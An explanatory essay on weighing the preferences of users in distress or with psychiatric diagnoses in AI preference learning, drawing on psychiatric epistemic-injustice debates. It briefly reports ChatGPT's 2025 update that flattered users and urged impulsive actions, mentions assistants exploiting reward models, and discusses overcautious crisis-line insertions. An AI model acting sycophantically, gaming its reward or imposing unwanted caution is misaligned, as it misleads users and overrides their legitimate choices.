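# Whose expressed preferences count when AI learns from people in distress or with psychiatric diagnoses

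## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements. Developers show people answers, record which ones they prefer, and train the assistant to give more answers like those. Once in use, the assistant also has to decide in each conversation how far to do what the user asks. Both processes rely on expressed preferences, meaning what people say, choose or rate as better, whether or not they would endorse it later. Some of these people are in distress, some have a psychiatric diagnosis, and some are unable at that moment to make the decision they face. Discounting here means giving their preferences less weight than other people's, or no weight at all. It can protect a person from a ruinous decision, but it can also be unjust, and the question is how to tell which it is in a given case.

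Ruth, a hypothetical user, has bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania (abnormally high mood and energy) and usually of depression. In March she is well. She uses an assistant for work emails, recipes and the occasional question about her medication, and she is tired of finding a crisis-line number under answers that have nothing to do with a crisis. She mentions her diagnosis and tells the assistant to leave the number out of ordinary answers. In September she is sleeping two hours a night and says she has never felt better. At four in the morning she asks for help moving her savings into a venture she heard about two days ago. The assistant explains the risks and suggests that she wait a week and talk to someone who knows her. It does not tell her how to make the transfer, and she gives the answer a thumbs-down.

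Sleeping very little without feeling tired and suddenly making large investments are textbook signs of mania, but a fair number of people starting a company also do these things.

Two decisions about Ruth are now open, and they are easy to confuse. The developer has to decide how much weight her thumbs-down gets in training the next version of the assistant. The assistant has to decide, that night, how far to do as she asks. The rule it follows in such decisions is its deference policy. One decision does not settle the other. The developer could discard Ruth's rating even though the assistant had given her every step of the transfer, or count it in full even though the assistant had not done everything she asked.

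The stakes also differ. Ruth's rating is combined with a very large number of others and affects strangers, including people with the same diagnosis who are well and tired of being handled with care. How cautious the assistant is affects only Ruth, but immediately and perhaps permanently. She may lose her savings if it is not cautious enough, or a chance she had every right to take if it is too cautious.

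The thumbs-down is also hard to interpret because it doesn't include a reason. Ruth may be angry that the assistant held back, she may have spotted a real mistake in what it said about the venture, or she may think it would have helped anyone who had never mentioned a diagnosis.

### How preference learning works

Preference learning means training a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with a language model that has already learned to write by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and using the reward model to train the language model further.

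The feedback usually begins with a person choosing between two answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a public collection of these choices. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. Developers ask for these choices because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or tact seldom have a single correct version.

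From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a score. The standard formula connecting scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the cautious answer to Ruth has a score of 2 and a step-by-step guide to the transfer has a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. The reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the cautious answer. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 in 100. A score therefore ranks an answer against others to the same question but does not measure its quality in absolute terms.

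In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with people's choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, and the adjustment is larger the less probable the choice was under the current scores. With the scores above, choosing the cautious answer shifts the scores in its favor with a strength of 0.27, while choosing the transfer guide shifts them the other way with a strength of 0.73. Even a single unexpected choice can therefore contribute to training, provided that it is included in the data.

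In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the assistant. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the assistant may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get high scores for answers that are no better. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimization, is based on the same formula.

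The formula has no term for who is choosing. It assumes that everyone who compares answers shares one underlying set of preferences, so disagreement between two people looks the same as one person wavering. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between people can bias the scores and leave the assistant poorly suited to the people it is meant for.

Ruth rated a single answer rather than comparing two, and developers can use such ratings as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that scores each response on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive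 actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes in combination had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy), and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. This is a reason to be wary of thumbs-down clicks on cautious answers, whether or not the user has a diagnosis.

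AI models now learn from more than human ratings. Preference labels may come from hired raters, experts, other AI models or programs that check whether a task was done correctly, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning. Developers also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Anthropic also has Claude produce training material from the document, including rankings of possible responses that no user has chosen between. What people like Ruth want can affect those rankings only through the wording of the principles and what the model has already learned about such people.

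Askell and colleagues ask the model to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives and to attend to their long-term flourishing. In her case, these two aims conflict in September. The document gives more definite guidance on her March request. Its example of a badly chosen rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", applied even when this is not in the person's interest. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained on such a rule would learn more broadly to put protecting itself before meeting the needs of the person it is talking to.

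### Where a preference can drop out

Ruth's preferences can drop out at three points. Two lie in the training and one in the conversation.

The earliest is that nobody asks her. Companies choose the people who compare answers, and Casper and colleagues collected what two of them had reported about their raters in 2022. At OpenAI, roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic had hired a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white. We cannot tell from these figures how many raters had been psychiatric patients. OpenAI had also selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgements. If the researchers thought a crisis-line number was harmless in any answer, an applicant who marked answers down for including one would have been less likely to be selected, even if nobody intended to exclude people with a diagnosis.

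It matters who is in the group of raters even if no single member has exemplary judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that a model can behave in a balanced way without balanced feedback from each rater, since balance can result from many distinct and even one-sided perspectives. It adds that people in marginalised positions sometimes notice faults that others overlook. Ruth in March is a good example, because someone who has never been shown an unwanted crisis-line number under a recipe may not see what is wrong with it.

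A developer may also collect Ruth's feedback but give it less weight. Some algorithms estimate how reliable each rater is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. A cruder method is to give less weight to a whole type of feedback, such as all thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which discounts everyone who has no other way to give feedback. Ruth would probably never find out that either method had been used.

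The third point is the conversation itself, where the assistant can override Ruth's request. It may refuse, give a less complete answer than she asked for, or put back the crisis-line text she had told it to leave out. Here she at least sees the result and can object. She has expressed preferences at two different times, which complicates the September conversation. According to Askell and colleagues, later instructions generally take precedence over earlier ones, except when the user has set up something earlier, such as a game, that determines how to treat what comes later. In March Ruth spoke of "ordinary answers" but made no rule for a night like this one. She and a worried friend would disagree about whether an answer about her savings at four in the morning is an ordinary one.

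### Distress, diagnosis and capacity

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating distress, psychiatric diagnosis and decision-making capacity as the same thing. Distress is suffering, such as grief, fear or despair, and it may last an hour or a year. A psychiatric diagnosis is a clinician's finding that a person's history fits a recognised disorder, and it commonly stays on the record through long periods of good health. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It is judged by how the person decides, not by their diagnosis, and many legal systems have a formal test for it.

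A person can be in great distress without having a psychiatric diagnosis or making a bad decision. For example, a man whose wife has just died may weep throughout his meeting with the undertaker and still make a sound choice of burial over cremation, because she had asked to be buried.

In March, Ruth has a diagnosis but is not in distress, and she has thought about what she wants from her assistant more carefully than most users do.

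A man with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen very low cheerfully insists on driving home and cannot follow his colleague's explanation of why he should not. He has no psychiatric diagnosis and feels no distress, but for the moment he lacks the capacity to decide whether to drive. He may well regain it half an hour after drinking some orange juice.

The facts influence one another. Terror can make it impossible to weigh anything up, and a manic episode can do the same to someone who feels wonderful. But an assistant that takes one fact as proof of another will be overprotective of the widower and of Ruth in March, and it may defer to a cheerful person who lacks the capacity to decide. In September, Ruth shows no distress, and the assistant knows her diagnosis because she told it. Her capacity is in doubt, but only for some decisions. She might be unable to weigh the risk to her savings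 and still be able to say whether she wants a crisis-line number under her recipes.

An assistant has less information than a doctor or a friend would. It has the user's words, perhaps some stored notes from earlier conversations, and the time of day.

### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

Philosophers use two terms from Miranda Fricker's work for the wrong that discounting might do. Each has a standard example from outside psychiatry.

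Testimonial injustice is giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the group they belong to. Fricker (2007) takes her main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in 1935. An all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man accused of rape, although his disabled left arm could not have dealt the blows his accuser received.

Hermeneutical injustice is the disadvantage people face when shared concepts do not fit their experience because their group had little part in making those concepts. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, retells Fricker's example of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in 1974 because a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, nobody had yet coined the term "sexual harassment", so she could tell the official only that her reasons were "personal", and her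 claim failed as a result.

Neither term covers every misjudgement of a person. On Fricker's account, a hearer who gives someone too little credibility through an honest mistake or mere carelessness does no testimonial injustice, as long as nothing about the misjudgement is ethically bad. She says hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that what the speaker says is true. Hearers also have to judge quickly, and they rely on stereotypes about groups to do it, which she thinks may be entirely proper if the stereotype is reliable.

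Ruth's case is therefore open to argument. If the assistant was cautious because she had slept two hours and had known of the venture for two days, it was responding to evidence about her that night, and it would have had much the same reason for caution with anyone. If it was cautious because its stored notes contained the word "bipolar", whether that was justified depends on what the word is evidence of. People with the diagnosis have manic episodes, and some lose their savings in one, but most of the time they are not in an episode. The same word was in the notes all summer, when Ruth was asking about recipes.

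## Are psychiatric patients unjustly disbelieved? The philosophical dispute

Psychiatrists face much the same difficulty with a diagnosis as Ruth's assistant does with the word "bipolar" in its notes. A patient tells them something they cannot check on the spot, and they know that the patient's illness sometimes causes false beliefs. Fricker developed her theory mainly for race and sex, which have no bearing on whether someone knows what they are talking about. Anyone who applies it to psychiatric patients has to show that it still holds when a hearer's doubts may have some basis.

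### The argument that patients suffer an injustice

Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that it does, and that psychiatric patients are even more exposed to this injustice than people with physical illnesses. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the stereotypes that hearers use to decide whom to believe rest on hostility and survive any amount of contrary evidence.
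2. Hostile stereotypes of mental illness are especially common and powerful. They portray patients as lazy, confused, dangerous or to blame for their condition.
3. Doctors absorb these stereotypes like everyone else, and their training also teaches them to trust "hard" evidence, such as scans and blood tests, over what a patient tells them.
4. Psychiatry has almost no hard evidence, so a diagnosis depends mainly on what patients say and how they behave.
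5. Doctors therefore often give patients' true reports less credit than they deserve. This wrongs the patients as people with knowledge to give, and it can lead to the wrong treatment.

As a modest remedy, they propose that doctors accept what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to.

Their three clinical examples don't support the argument equally well. In Munich, a young man on an acute ward said that he was related to the then Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a delusion of grandeur, but it was true. Very few people are related to a Soviet leader, though, so someone outside psychiatry, such as a hotel clerk, would probably have doubted him too.

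The second patient was a former nun in her early fifties. A person working on her house alerted the police, who found smoke damage but no sign of a fire, and doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. She explained that she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits. No one disputed that she had burned it, only what it meant. She showed no psychotic symptoms during a week on the ward, and a tribunal then decided that her beliefs were compatible with her religion and ended the detention.

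In the third and most telling example, passers-by alerted the police to a young man who had spent about an hour at the top of a cliff, close to the edge. He agreed to enter hospital and stay there, but the staff did not trust him to keep his word and detained him. His community nurse told the tribunal that he had had suicidal thoughts for many years, had often gone to the same cliff, and had been a voluntary patient several times before. All of this was in his notes, but the staff relied instead on a general idea of what suicidal people do.

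The stereotype that people with schizophrenia are violent has some basis but can still mislead. According to Crichton and colleagues, 8% of people with the diagnosis commit a violent act in a given year, compared with 2% of the general population. The risk is four times as high, but 92% of those diagnosed commit no violent act that year. If a doctor refuses to believe a woman who says she has no violent thoughts, purely because of her diagnosis, the doctor is treating a difference in averages as proof about her.

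Delusions are a harder test, because the patient does hold false beliefs. Sanati and Kyratsous (2014), in *Epistemic Injustice and Assessments of Delusions*, describe a young Ghanaian woman, J.N., who entered a psychiatric unit for mothers and babies two weeks after giving birth. She said that doctors had infected her baby and were spying on her through cameras. Later she accused a nurse of sleeping with her partner, citing the nurse's tone of voice on the telephone as proof. The staff believed none of these claims, but her partner was having an affair, apparently with someone other than the nurse.

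Their other patient, M.G., was a young African-Caribbean man diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood disturbances. Police took him to hospital after he threatened someone who, he said, had abused a close relative. He also believed that the television was referring to him, and the staff assumed that the abuse, which had really happened, was another delusion.

Sanati and Kyratsous think that the staff in both cases moved from "this belief is irrational" to "this person is irrational". That inference is weaker than it looks, because M.G.'s beliefs about the television give staff a reason to doubt him if he says that strangers on the bus are discussing him, but much less reason to doubt him when he says that somebody abused his relative, which the family might have been able to confirm.

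### When an account becomes a symptom

Hermeneutical injustice can arise even when a clinician believes everything a patient says, because the clinician may still not understand what the patient means. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* (2024) takes its main example from autism. Many autistic people repeatedly rub or wave their hands, which they call stimming. Psychiatrists count repetitive behaviour as a symptom of autism, and therapists have often tried to eliminate it with applied behaviour analysis. This treatment, the most common one for autism in the United States, rewards children for behaving more typically.

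Autistic adults describe the same movements as a way of coping. One woman said that waving her hands in a crowded lift had helped her prevent panic attacks. Another, the writer Bascom, recalled adults holding her hands down when she was six, and wrote that her hands tell her what she thinks and remembers. A therapist who sees these movements only as a symptom has no reason to ask what they are for.

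These accounts show that therapists were missing information that only autistic people could have given them. But the accounts come from people who chose to write or take part in research, so they cannot establish what share of children the treatment harmed.

Unlike Carmita Wood, who had no term for what her professor did, autistic people have had the terms "stimming" and "neurodiversity" for years. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* uses the term "contributory injustice" for cases like this, in which a marginalised group has the concepts it needs but the dominant group does not share them. The paper is about people whose hallucinations have a spiritual meaning for them. Clinicians, relatives and even their own faith community may misunderstand them.

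*Threats to epistemic agency in young people with unusual experiences and beliefs* discusses consultations in which patients tried to talk about the content of their symptoms and asked questions about them, but the psychiatrists avoided answering. A psychiatrist can respond to patients without agreeing with them. For example, he can ask a woman what her voices say and when they started without accepting that they belong to her dead mother.

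Medical concepts can also help people by replacing worse explanations of their experience. In *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls Fricker's example of a woman who blamed herself, as did her husband, until a group discussion introduced her to the idea of postpartum depression. She was relieved to have her experience translated into a diagnosis. Aftab thinks the harm begins when the medical account becomes so dominant that people lose access to any other.

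### What patients keep to themselves

Some reports never reach a doctor. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls it testimonial smothering when people leave out whatever they expect the hearer to misunderstand. *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry* (Sakakibara, 2023) retells Dotson's example of Cassandra Byers Harvin, a black woman who told a white woman in a library that she was researching how to raise black sons in America. The white woman immediately asked how that was any different from raising white sons. Harvin made an excuse and left.

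Dotson attributes this silence to a combination of three circumstances: speaking seems unsafe, the hearer seems unable to understand, and that inability comes from a harmful kind of ignorance. The psychiatrist Sakakibara imagines a depressed gay man whose friend has revealed his sexuality to others. If his psychiatrist seems to know nothing about such problems, he may never mention what happened, and she will treat his depression without knowing a likely cause.

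Some patients describe holding back from talking about their mental health. *Service user perspectives and experiences of their diagnosis of psychotic major depression* reports interviews with people who had experienced depression with psychotic symptoms. Some feared that professionals would not believe them or would send them to hospital. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed about 90 TikTok videos on the subject. Of these, 31 presented disclosure as leading to punishment and 17 mentioned a wish to stay out of hospital, though people who post such videos are not a representative sample of patients.

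Not all of this is smothering, however. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts to avoid being detained may expect the doctor to believe them if they disclose those thoughts. More sympathetic listening would not remove their motive for hiding them while telling the truth could still lead to detention. Crichton and colleagues describe a further trap for experienced patients, who learn to hide psychotic symptoms. When one of them does mention a symptom, the psychiatrist may conclude that the illness must be severe because the patient could not hide it.

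### Why some psychiatrists reject the charge

In *What does epistemic injustice add?*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) defend their earlier advice that psychiatrists should not change their practice in response to these arguments. They agree that psychiatrists sometimes commit epistemic injustice and that it is wrong, but they deny that psychiatrists need the concept to see or correct it.

Kious and colleagues start from the premise that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race, is often relevant to a person's ability to know things. Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, quotes their example of a depressed and suicidal patient in an emergency room. He denies any recent suicide attempt, but his blood contains a nearly toxic level of paracetamol and there are marks around his neck. Kious and colleagues would doubt him and look for other explanations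 of the marks. It is hard to see what else a responsible doctor could do, since the patient might die if the doctor believed him and sent him home.

Ordinary expertise also gives doctors reasons to disagree with patients. Sakakibara imagines a man with schizophrenia who is stable on medication and wants to replace the medication with a herbal remedy he read about online. His psychiatrist should tell him firmly that the remedy lacks evidence and that he risks a relapse. She would say much the same to a diabetic who wanted to replace insulin with a herbal remedy.

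Kious and colleagues also argue that the concept of epistemic injustice is redundant. The staff who detained the man from the cliff should have read his notes, but any decent standard of practice already requires that, and "bad clinical reasoning" is an adequate name for such failures. Doctors also did not need Fricker's work to learn that patients should take part in decisions about their care. Kious and colleagues found 127 publications from 2006, the year before her book on the subject appeared, that used the phrase "shared decision-making", and apparently none of them mentioned epistemic injustice.

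Their last concern is that if psychiatrists come to fear accusations of injustice, they may believe more than the evidence supports, and patients may come to see any doubt as a betrayal. In the emergency room, a doctor with that fear might hesitate to ask about the marks, and a mistake like that could be fatal. Kious and colleagues present no data showing that this has happened, but the danger is plausible.

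### Aftab's answer and the question of evidence

Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, replies that doctors can treat patients justly without believing everything they say. Justice requires doctors to give each statement the credence it merits and to apply their usual standards of fairness to stigmatised groups. Aftab's example is a psychiatric patient with a serious physical complaint whom doctors dismiss as anxious. This happened to Elyn Saks, whose case Sakakibara recounts. Saks was bleeding around the brain when she went to an emergency room with an unusual and severe headache, but the doctor did not examine her properly because she had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

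Kious and colleagues accept that cases like this are unjust, but say that they are already bad medicine, which would make the idea of epistemic injustice redundant. In *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, Aftab replies that it would be odd to ask what racial justice adds to good medicine. Aftab's more substantial reply, which answers the charge of redundancy well, is that clinicians short of time can usually find a way to justify what their biases suggest, and that the accepted standards may themselves be mistaken. For example, many doctors did not take patients' reports of severe and prolonged antidepressant withdrawal seriously, which delayed official recognition of the problem. A doctor who faithfully followed the standards of the time could have made the same mistake.

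Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, add that complaints have persisted despite the existing safeguards. They also mention that the decision to disbelieve J.N. rested on the word of her partner, who had said that her accusations of infidelity were delusional. He was not an impartial witness, since he was the person she was accusing.

The real disagreement is over what Aftab calls a corrective norm, a slogan such as "believe patients" that would counteract a habit of treating them as unreliable. Kious and colleagues see this as a demand for extra deference, which would distort good reasoning. Suppose the evidence makes a report 80% likely to be true, and a prejudiced doctor puts it at 60%. A rule of believing patients more than feels natural would move this doctor towards the right figure, but it would push a colleague already at 80% too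 high.

Whether such a rule would help therefore depends on how often doctors underestimate patients, and by how much. Kidd and colleagues point to a large literature of patients' bad experiences, many of which can be interpreted as injustice. But a patient's report of not being believed does not by itself show whether the doctor had good reason for doubt. Lavalle, Russell and colleagues (2026) describe the empirical evidence on psychosis as sparse and fragmented in *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*. When they wrote, they had only begun screening studies for what they expect to be the first comprehensive review.

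### Narrower versions of the claim

Some philosophers have tried to restrict the concept to the cases where it is most clearly useful. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* proposes applying it mainly to what patients say about their own experience. Other people can find out who a man's relatives are or whether J.N.'s partner is unfaithful, but only J.N. can say what her fear feels like or whether a treatment has eased it. The paper therefore defends the staff's doubts about J.N., provided they were trying to check her claim. She had recently been psychotic and had just made a false accusation on the same subject.

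This works well for Saks, who was the best authority on how bad her headache was. It is harder to apply to intentions. The man at the cliff knew better than anyone that he meant to stay in hospital, but he could only predict whether he would still mean it at midnight. His record as a voluntary patient was better evidence for that prediction than his word alone.

Bortolotti restricts the concept differently. On this account, clinicians may disagree with what people say about their own feelings and concerns, but justice requires engaging with it before discounting it. Two recorded conversations in British emergency services illustrate the failure to engage. Robert, a student, said that he was miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that he sometimes smiled and had social events to go to that evening, and offered only a self-help website and the university counselling he already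 had. Gemma said that her obsessive-compulsive disorder would not let her eat, and a practitioner encouraged her to have whatever she fancied.

Robert later returned to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose. Three months later, Gemma had lost much more weight and met the criteria for anorexia. Bortolotti grants that better conversations might not have prevented any of this, and that two examples cannot show how common the problem is. Mad in America's *Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Mental Health Encounters* summarises an article whose argument fits these examples. The article holds that philosophers have focused too much on delusions and that the concept of epistemic injustice may be more useful for children and young people.

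### Objections from outside the profession

All of these proposals leave the clinician as the judge. Psychiatric survivors, who regard their treatment as something they had to survive, and abolitionists, who want to end forced treatment or psychiatry itself, often object to this. Their objection is that a doctor who can detain a patient is not a neutral judge of the patient's reasons for refusing detention.

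Kennedy's *Delusions* (2024) addresses practitioners but shares part of this objection. Drawing on research with people whom psychiatrists had labelled delusional, Kennedy argues that the lack of any help for them that doesn't treat their beliefs as pathological is itself an epistemic injustice. The philosopher Justin Garson goes further in rethinking the beliefs themselves. He argues for seeing madness as a strategy instead of a dysfunction, as Palafox-Harris and Sullivan Bissett explain in *Reconceptualizing Delusion*. If that is right, a clinician who asks only what has gone wrong in a patient's mind may overlook what a belief does for the patient.

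The abolitionist has a strong point about concealment, because ending forced treatment would remove one of the main reasons for it. But people would still have to decide whom to believe. Whoever supported J.N. in place of a psychiatrist would have to judge her accusation against the nurse, and someone would have to judge how seriously to take M.G.'s threat.

### Two hard cases

The psychiatrist Ronald Pies, commenting on Aftab's post, dislikes the term "epistemic injustice" but gives an example that both sides could accept. A patient with delirium, or acute confusion, insists that there is a lion in the emergency room, and also says that he feels sick and that a nurse was rude to him. His delirium is an excellent reason to doubt that there is a lion, but not in itself a reason to doubt his other two claims.

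This suggests that, whichever side of the dispute is right, it is unjust to believe someone less because of the group they belong to rather than because of evidence about them and their claim. A diagnosis can be part of that evidence, but only for claims it bears on, and it should count for less as the hearer learns more about the person.

People with psychosis often lack insight, which in psychiatry means awareness that one is ill. This makes them a difficult case for the claim that psychiatric patients are unjustly disbelieved. Lavalle and colleagues ask whether some loss of credibility reflects the illness itself rather than an injustice, but they stress that psychosis does not affect everything a person experiences. For example, a man might hear his neighbours insulting him through the wall, although the flat next door is empty. He might also say that he is not ill and refuse medication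 because it makes him too restless to sit through a meal.

The empty flat is good evidence against what he says about the neighbours and weakens his claim to be well. It has no bearing on his restlessness, which he is best placed to report. If the doctor treats the refusal itself as proof that he lacks insight, his disagreement can never count in his favour. *The relationship between capacity and credibility* points out that assessors of decision-making capacity also judge a person's credibility, so this kind of prejudice can affect his formal assessment too.

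Eating disorders are a harder case for the principle, because concealment can be part of the illness. Suppose a woman with anorexia says that she finished her lunch. Her diagnosis bears directly on this claim, so a nurse who has just met her has some reason to check. But *Externalizing your eating disorder*, an interview study, warns against automatically treating patients as untrustworthy just because of their diagnosis. The woman's diagnosis gives the nurse no reason to doubt her when she says that her chest hurts or that another patient is bullying her.

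Stereotypes about eating disorders can also lead people to doubt the opposite claim. Gemma thought the practitioner had not taken her seriously because she did not look underweight. *I feel like there's going to have to be catastrophe* (Healey, Caxaj and Nouvet, 2026) likewise describes people struggling to get doctors to recognise their eating disorders at all.

Checking is fairer than disbelief because it lets the woman show that she is telling the truth. If her weight rises over the next three weeks as expected for someone eating her lunches, the nurse has evidence about her in particular. It would then be prejudiced to keep assuming, from her diagnosis alone, that she is lying.

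## From disbelieving a patient to discounting a user's preferences

Doctors in the United States who are deciding whether to prescribe opioids often check a patient's word against a computer's estimate of how likely that patient is to misuse the drugs. This estimate is much harder to judge than a weight on a set of scales, because a nurse knows what the scales measure and roughly how far to trust them.

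Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes how such an estimate affected a woman named Kathryn. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, citing the high risk scores in her chart, and pharmacies turned her away too. She had never misused drugs, but nothing she said could outweigh the scores. The company that owns NarxCare, the software that produced them, does not reveal which facts the software uses or how it weighs them.

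Pozzi argues that doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, Fricker's term for a sign that hearers use to decide whom to believe. Doctors depend on such signs most when no injury shows on an X-ray, as with chronic pain. In one study Pozzi cites, clinicians reported that when they saw a worrying drug record for a new patient, they declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Pozzi accepts that a doctor may disregard what a patient says for valid reasons, but argues that the score is not one, because it applies a pattern found across a population to one person without further inquiry into that person's case.

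That complaint is too broad, since doctors apply population patterns to individuals all the time and could hardly diagnose anything otherwise. The secrecy is a more serious problem, because a doctor who does not know whether Kathryn's score reflects ten recent prescriptions or an old arrest cannot judge how much it should count against her word.

Gillett (2023) replied from the perspective of psychiatry. As Pozzi reports the argument, psychiatry without algorithms is "far from a utopia", and an injustice that involves software is not essentially different from one that doesn't. Pozzi grants that unaided doctors are often unjust but thinks the software makes things worse. If one prejudiced doctor refuses Kathryn pain relief, she may find another who believes her, whereas a high score can count against her at every hospital and pharmacy that consults it. She has little chance of correcting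 the score, and a sympathetic doctor has little evidence to counter it. This is a good argument about recourse, but it doesn't settle whether the scores cause more patients to be wrongly suspected than doctors' own judgment would.

### When phone data contradict a patient

Psychiatrists may eventually assess mood through digital phenotyping, which infers someone's mental state from data that their phone or watch collects, such as movement, sleep and calls. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, ask what will happen when the data suggest depression and the patient denies it. They fear that psychiatrists will trust the data because they look objective, and may even count the denial as a further symptom. They cite the case of Andrew, a man with a history of psychosis, whom staff detained because he was "excessively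 polite" and had worn a suit to his grandmother's funeral.

The data are less decisive than they look. Slack and Barclay describe a study that used phones to monitor 63 people with schizophrenia. Its method for predicting relapse had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%, so it caught 89% of relapses but also raised the alarm in 25% of cases where no relapse was coming. If 10 patients in a group of 100 were about to relapse, the method would flag about 9 of them, along with 22 or 23 of the other 90. Most of the flagged patients would therefore be right to say that they were not about to relapse. Their phone data might have changed for another reason, such as a broken leg or a phone left on the table.

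Lalumera (2025), in *Ameliorating Epistemic Injustice with Digital Health Technologies*, imagines a case in which the same kind of data help the patient. A professor in her forties overspends, misses deadlines and collects driving fines. She reads about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adult women, recognises herself in the description and asks for an assessment. The psychiatrist sees average test results and a successful career, and does not diagnose ADHD. Years later, an app records her impulsive spending and her swings between intense focus and long unproductive spells, and she gets the diagnosis. This is clearly better for her, but her own account was taken seriously only after the app's data supported it.

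Lalumera also argues that a test should outweigh the patient's word only as far as its accuracy warrants. A laboratory pregnancy test is about 99% accurate, so a doctor may reasonably trust it over a woman who says she isn't pregnant. A physical examination for a torn knee cartilage is only about 70% accurate, so it should not override what the patient reports. Even an excellent scan does not settle whether to operate on the knee, because the patient may prefer to go home without an operation.

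Slack and Barclay would agree with most of this. They want the data to prompt a conversation with the patient at most, and never to be the sole justification for detention or forced treatment. They also accept that phone data could back up a patient who says a drug isn't working. The remaining disagreement is about what psychiatrists will do in practice, and there is little evidence on that because so few validated tools are in use.

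### The Karim chatbot

Kathryn had the chance to tell her doctors something, even if they could doubt it. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2025) is concerned with people who never get that chance. It uses the philosopher Christopher Hookway's term participatory injustice. Hookway describes a teacher who answers a pupil's requests for information but ignores the pupil's questions when they are meant to move the discussion forward. The teacher does not treat the pupil as someone who could contribute, despite not thinking the pupil is lying.

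Pozzi and De Proost discuss Karim, an Arabic-speaking chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched in March 2016 to support Syrian refugees in Lebanon. X2AI developed it from Tess, an American chatbot for people with anxiety or mild depression. Tess supplemented human therapists, but Karim worked without professional supervision. The pilot involved 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees. The developers hired Syrians only to fix problems with dialect. According to Pozzi and De Proost, the refugees served as test subjects and had no part in discussions of how the chatbot should work. Refugees whose distress did not fit the concepts built into Karim could not change those concepts.

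Pozzi and De Proost suggest that prejudice at the company was to blame, but they offer little evidence. A tight budget could have produced the same chatbot. Whatever the cause, the company had no good way to learn what it had misunderstood about its users. Karim was not unusual in this. Slack and Barclay cite a review of 132 studies of algorithmic tools in mental health care, only four of which substantially involved people with lived experience.

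### Is discounting a preference the same wrong as disbelief?

Kathryn's statement that she had never misused drugs could be disbelieved because it was either true or false. It is not obvious what there is to disbelieve in Ruth's thumbs-down in September, which is not a statement and could mean several things. She may be making a factual claim, for instance that the assistant got something wrong about the venture. She may be making a value judgement, that a chance of a fortune matters more to her than safe savings. Or she may be claiming authority over her own life, on the grounds that the money is hers and the assistant should help whether or not it approves.

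Testimonial injustice applies directly to the factual claim. If a developer ignores Ruth's correction because she has bipolar disorder, Ruth is in much the same position as Kathryn. Ignoring her value judgement is a different wrong, because it treats her priorities as mistakes or as less important than other people's. Denying someone the authority to decide is a third wrong. A surgeon might believe everything a man says about his knee, respect his dislike of hospitals, and still wrong him by operating without his consent.

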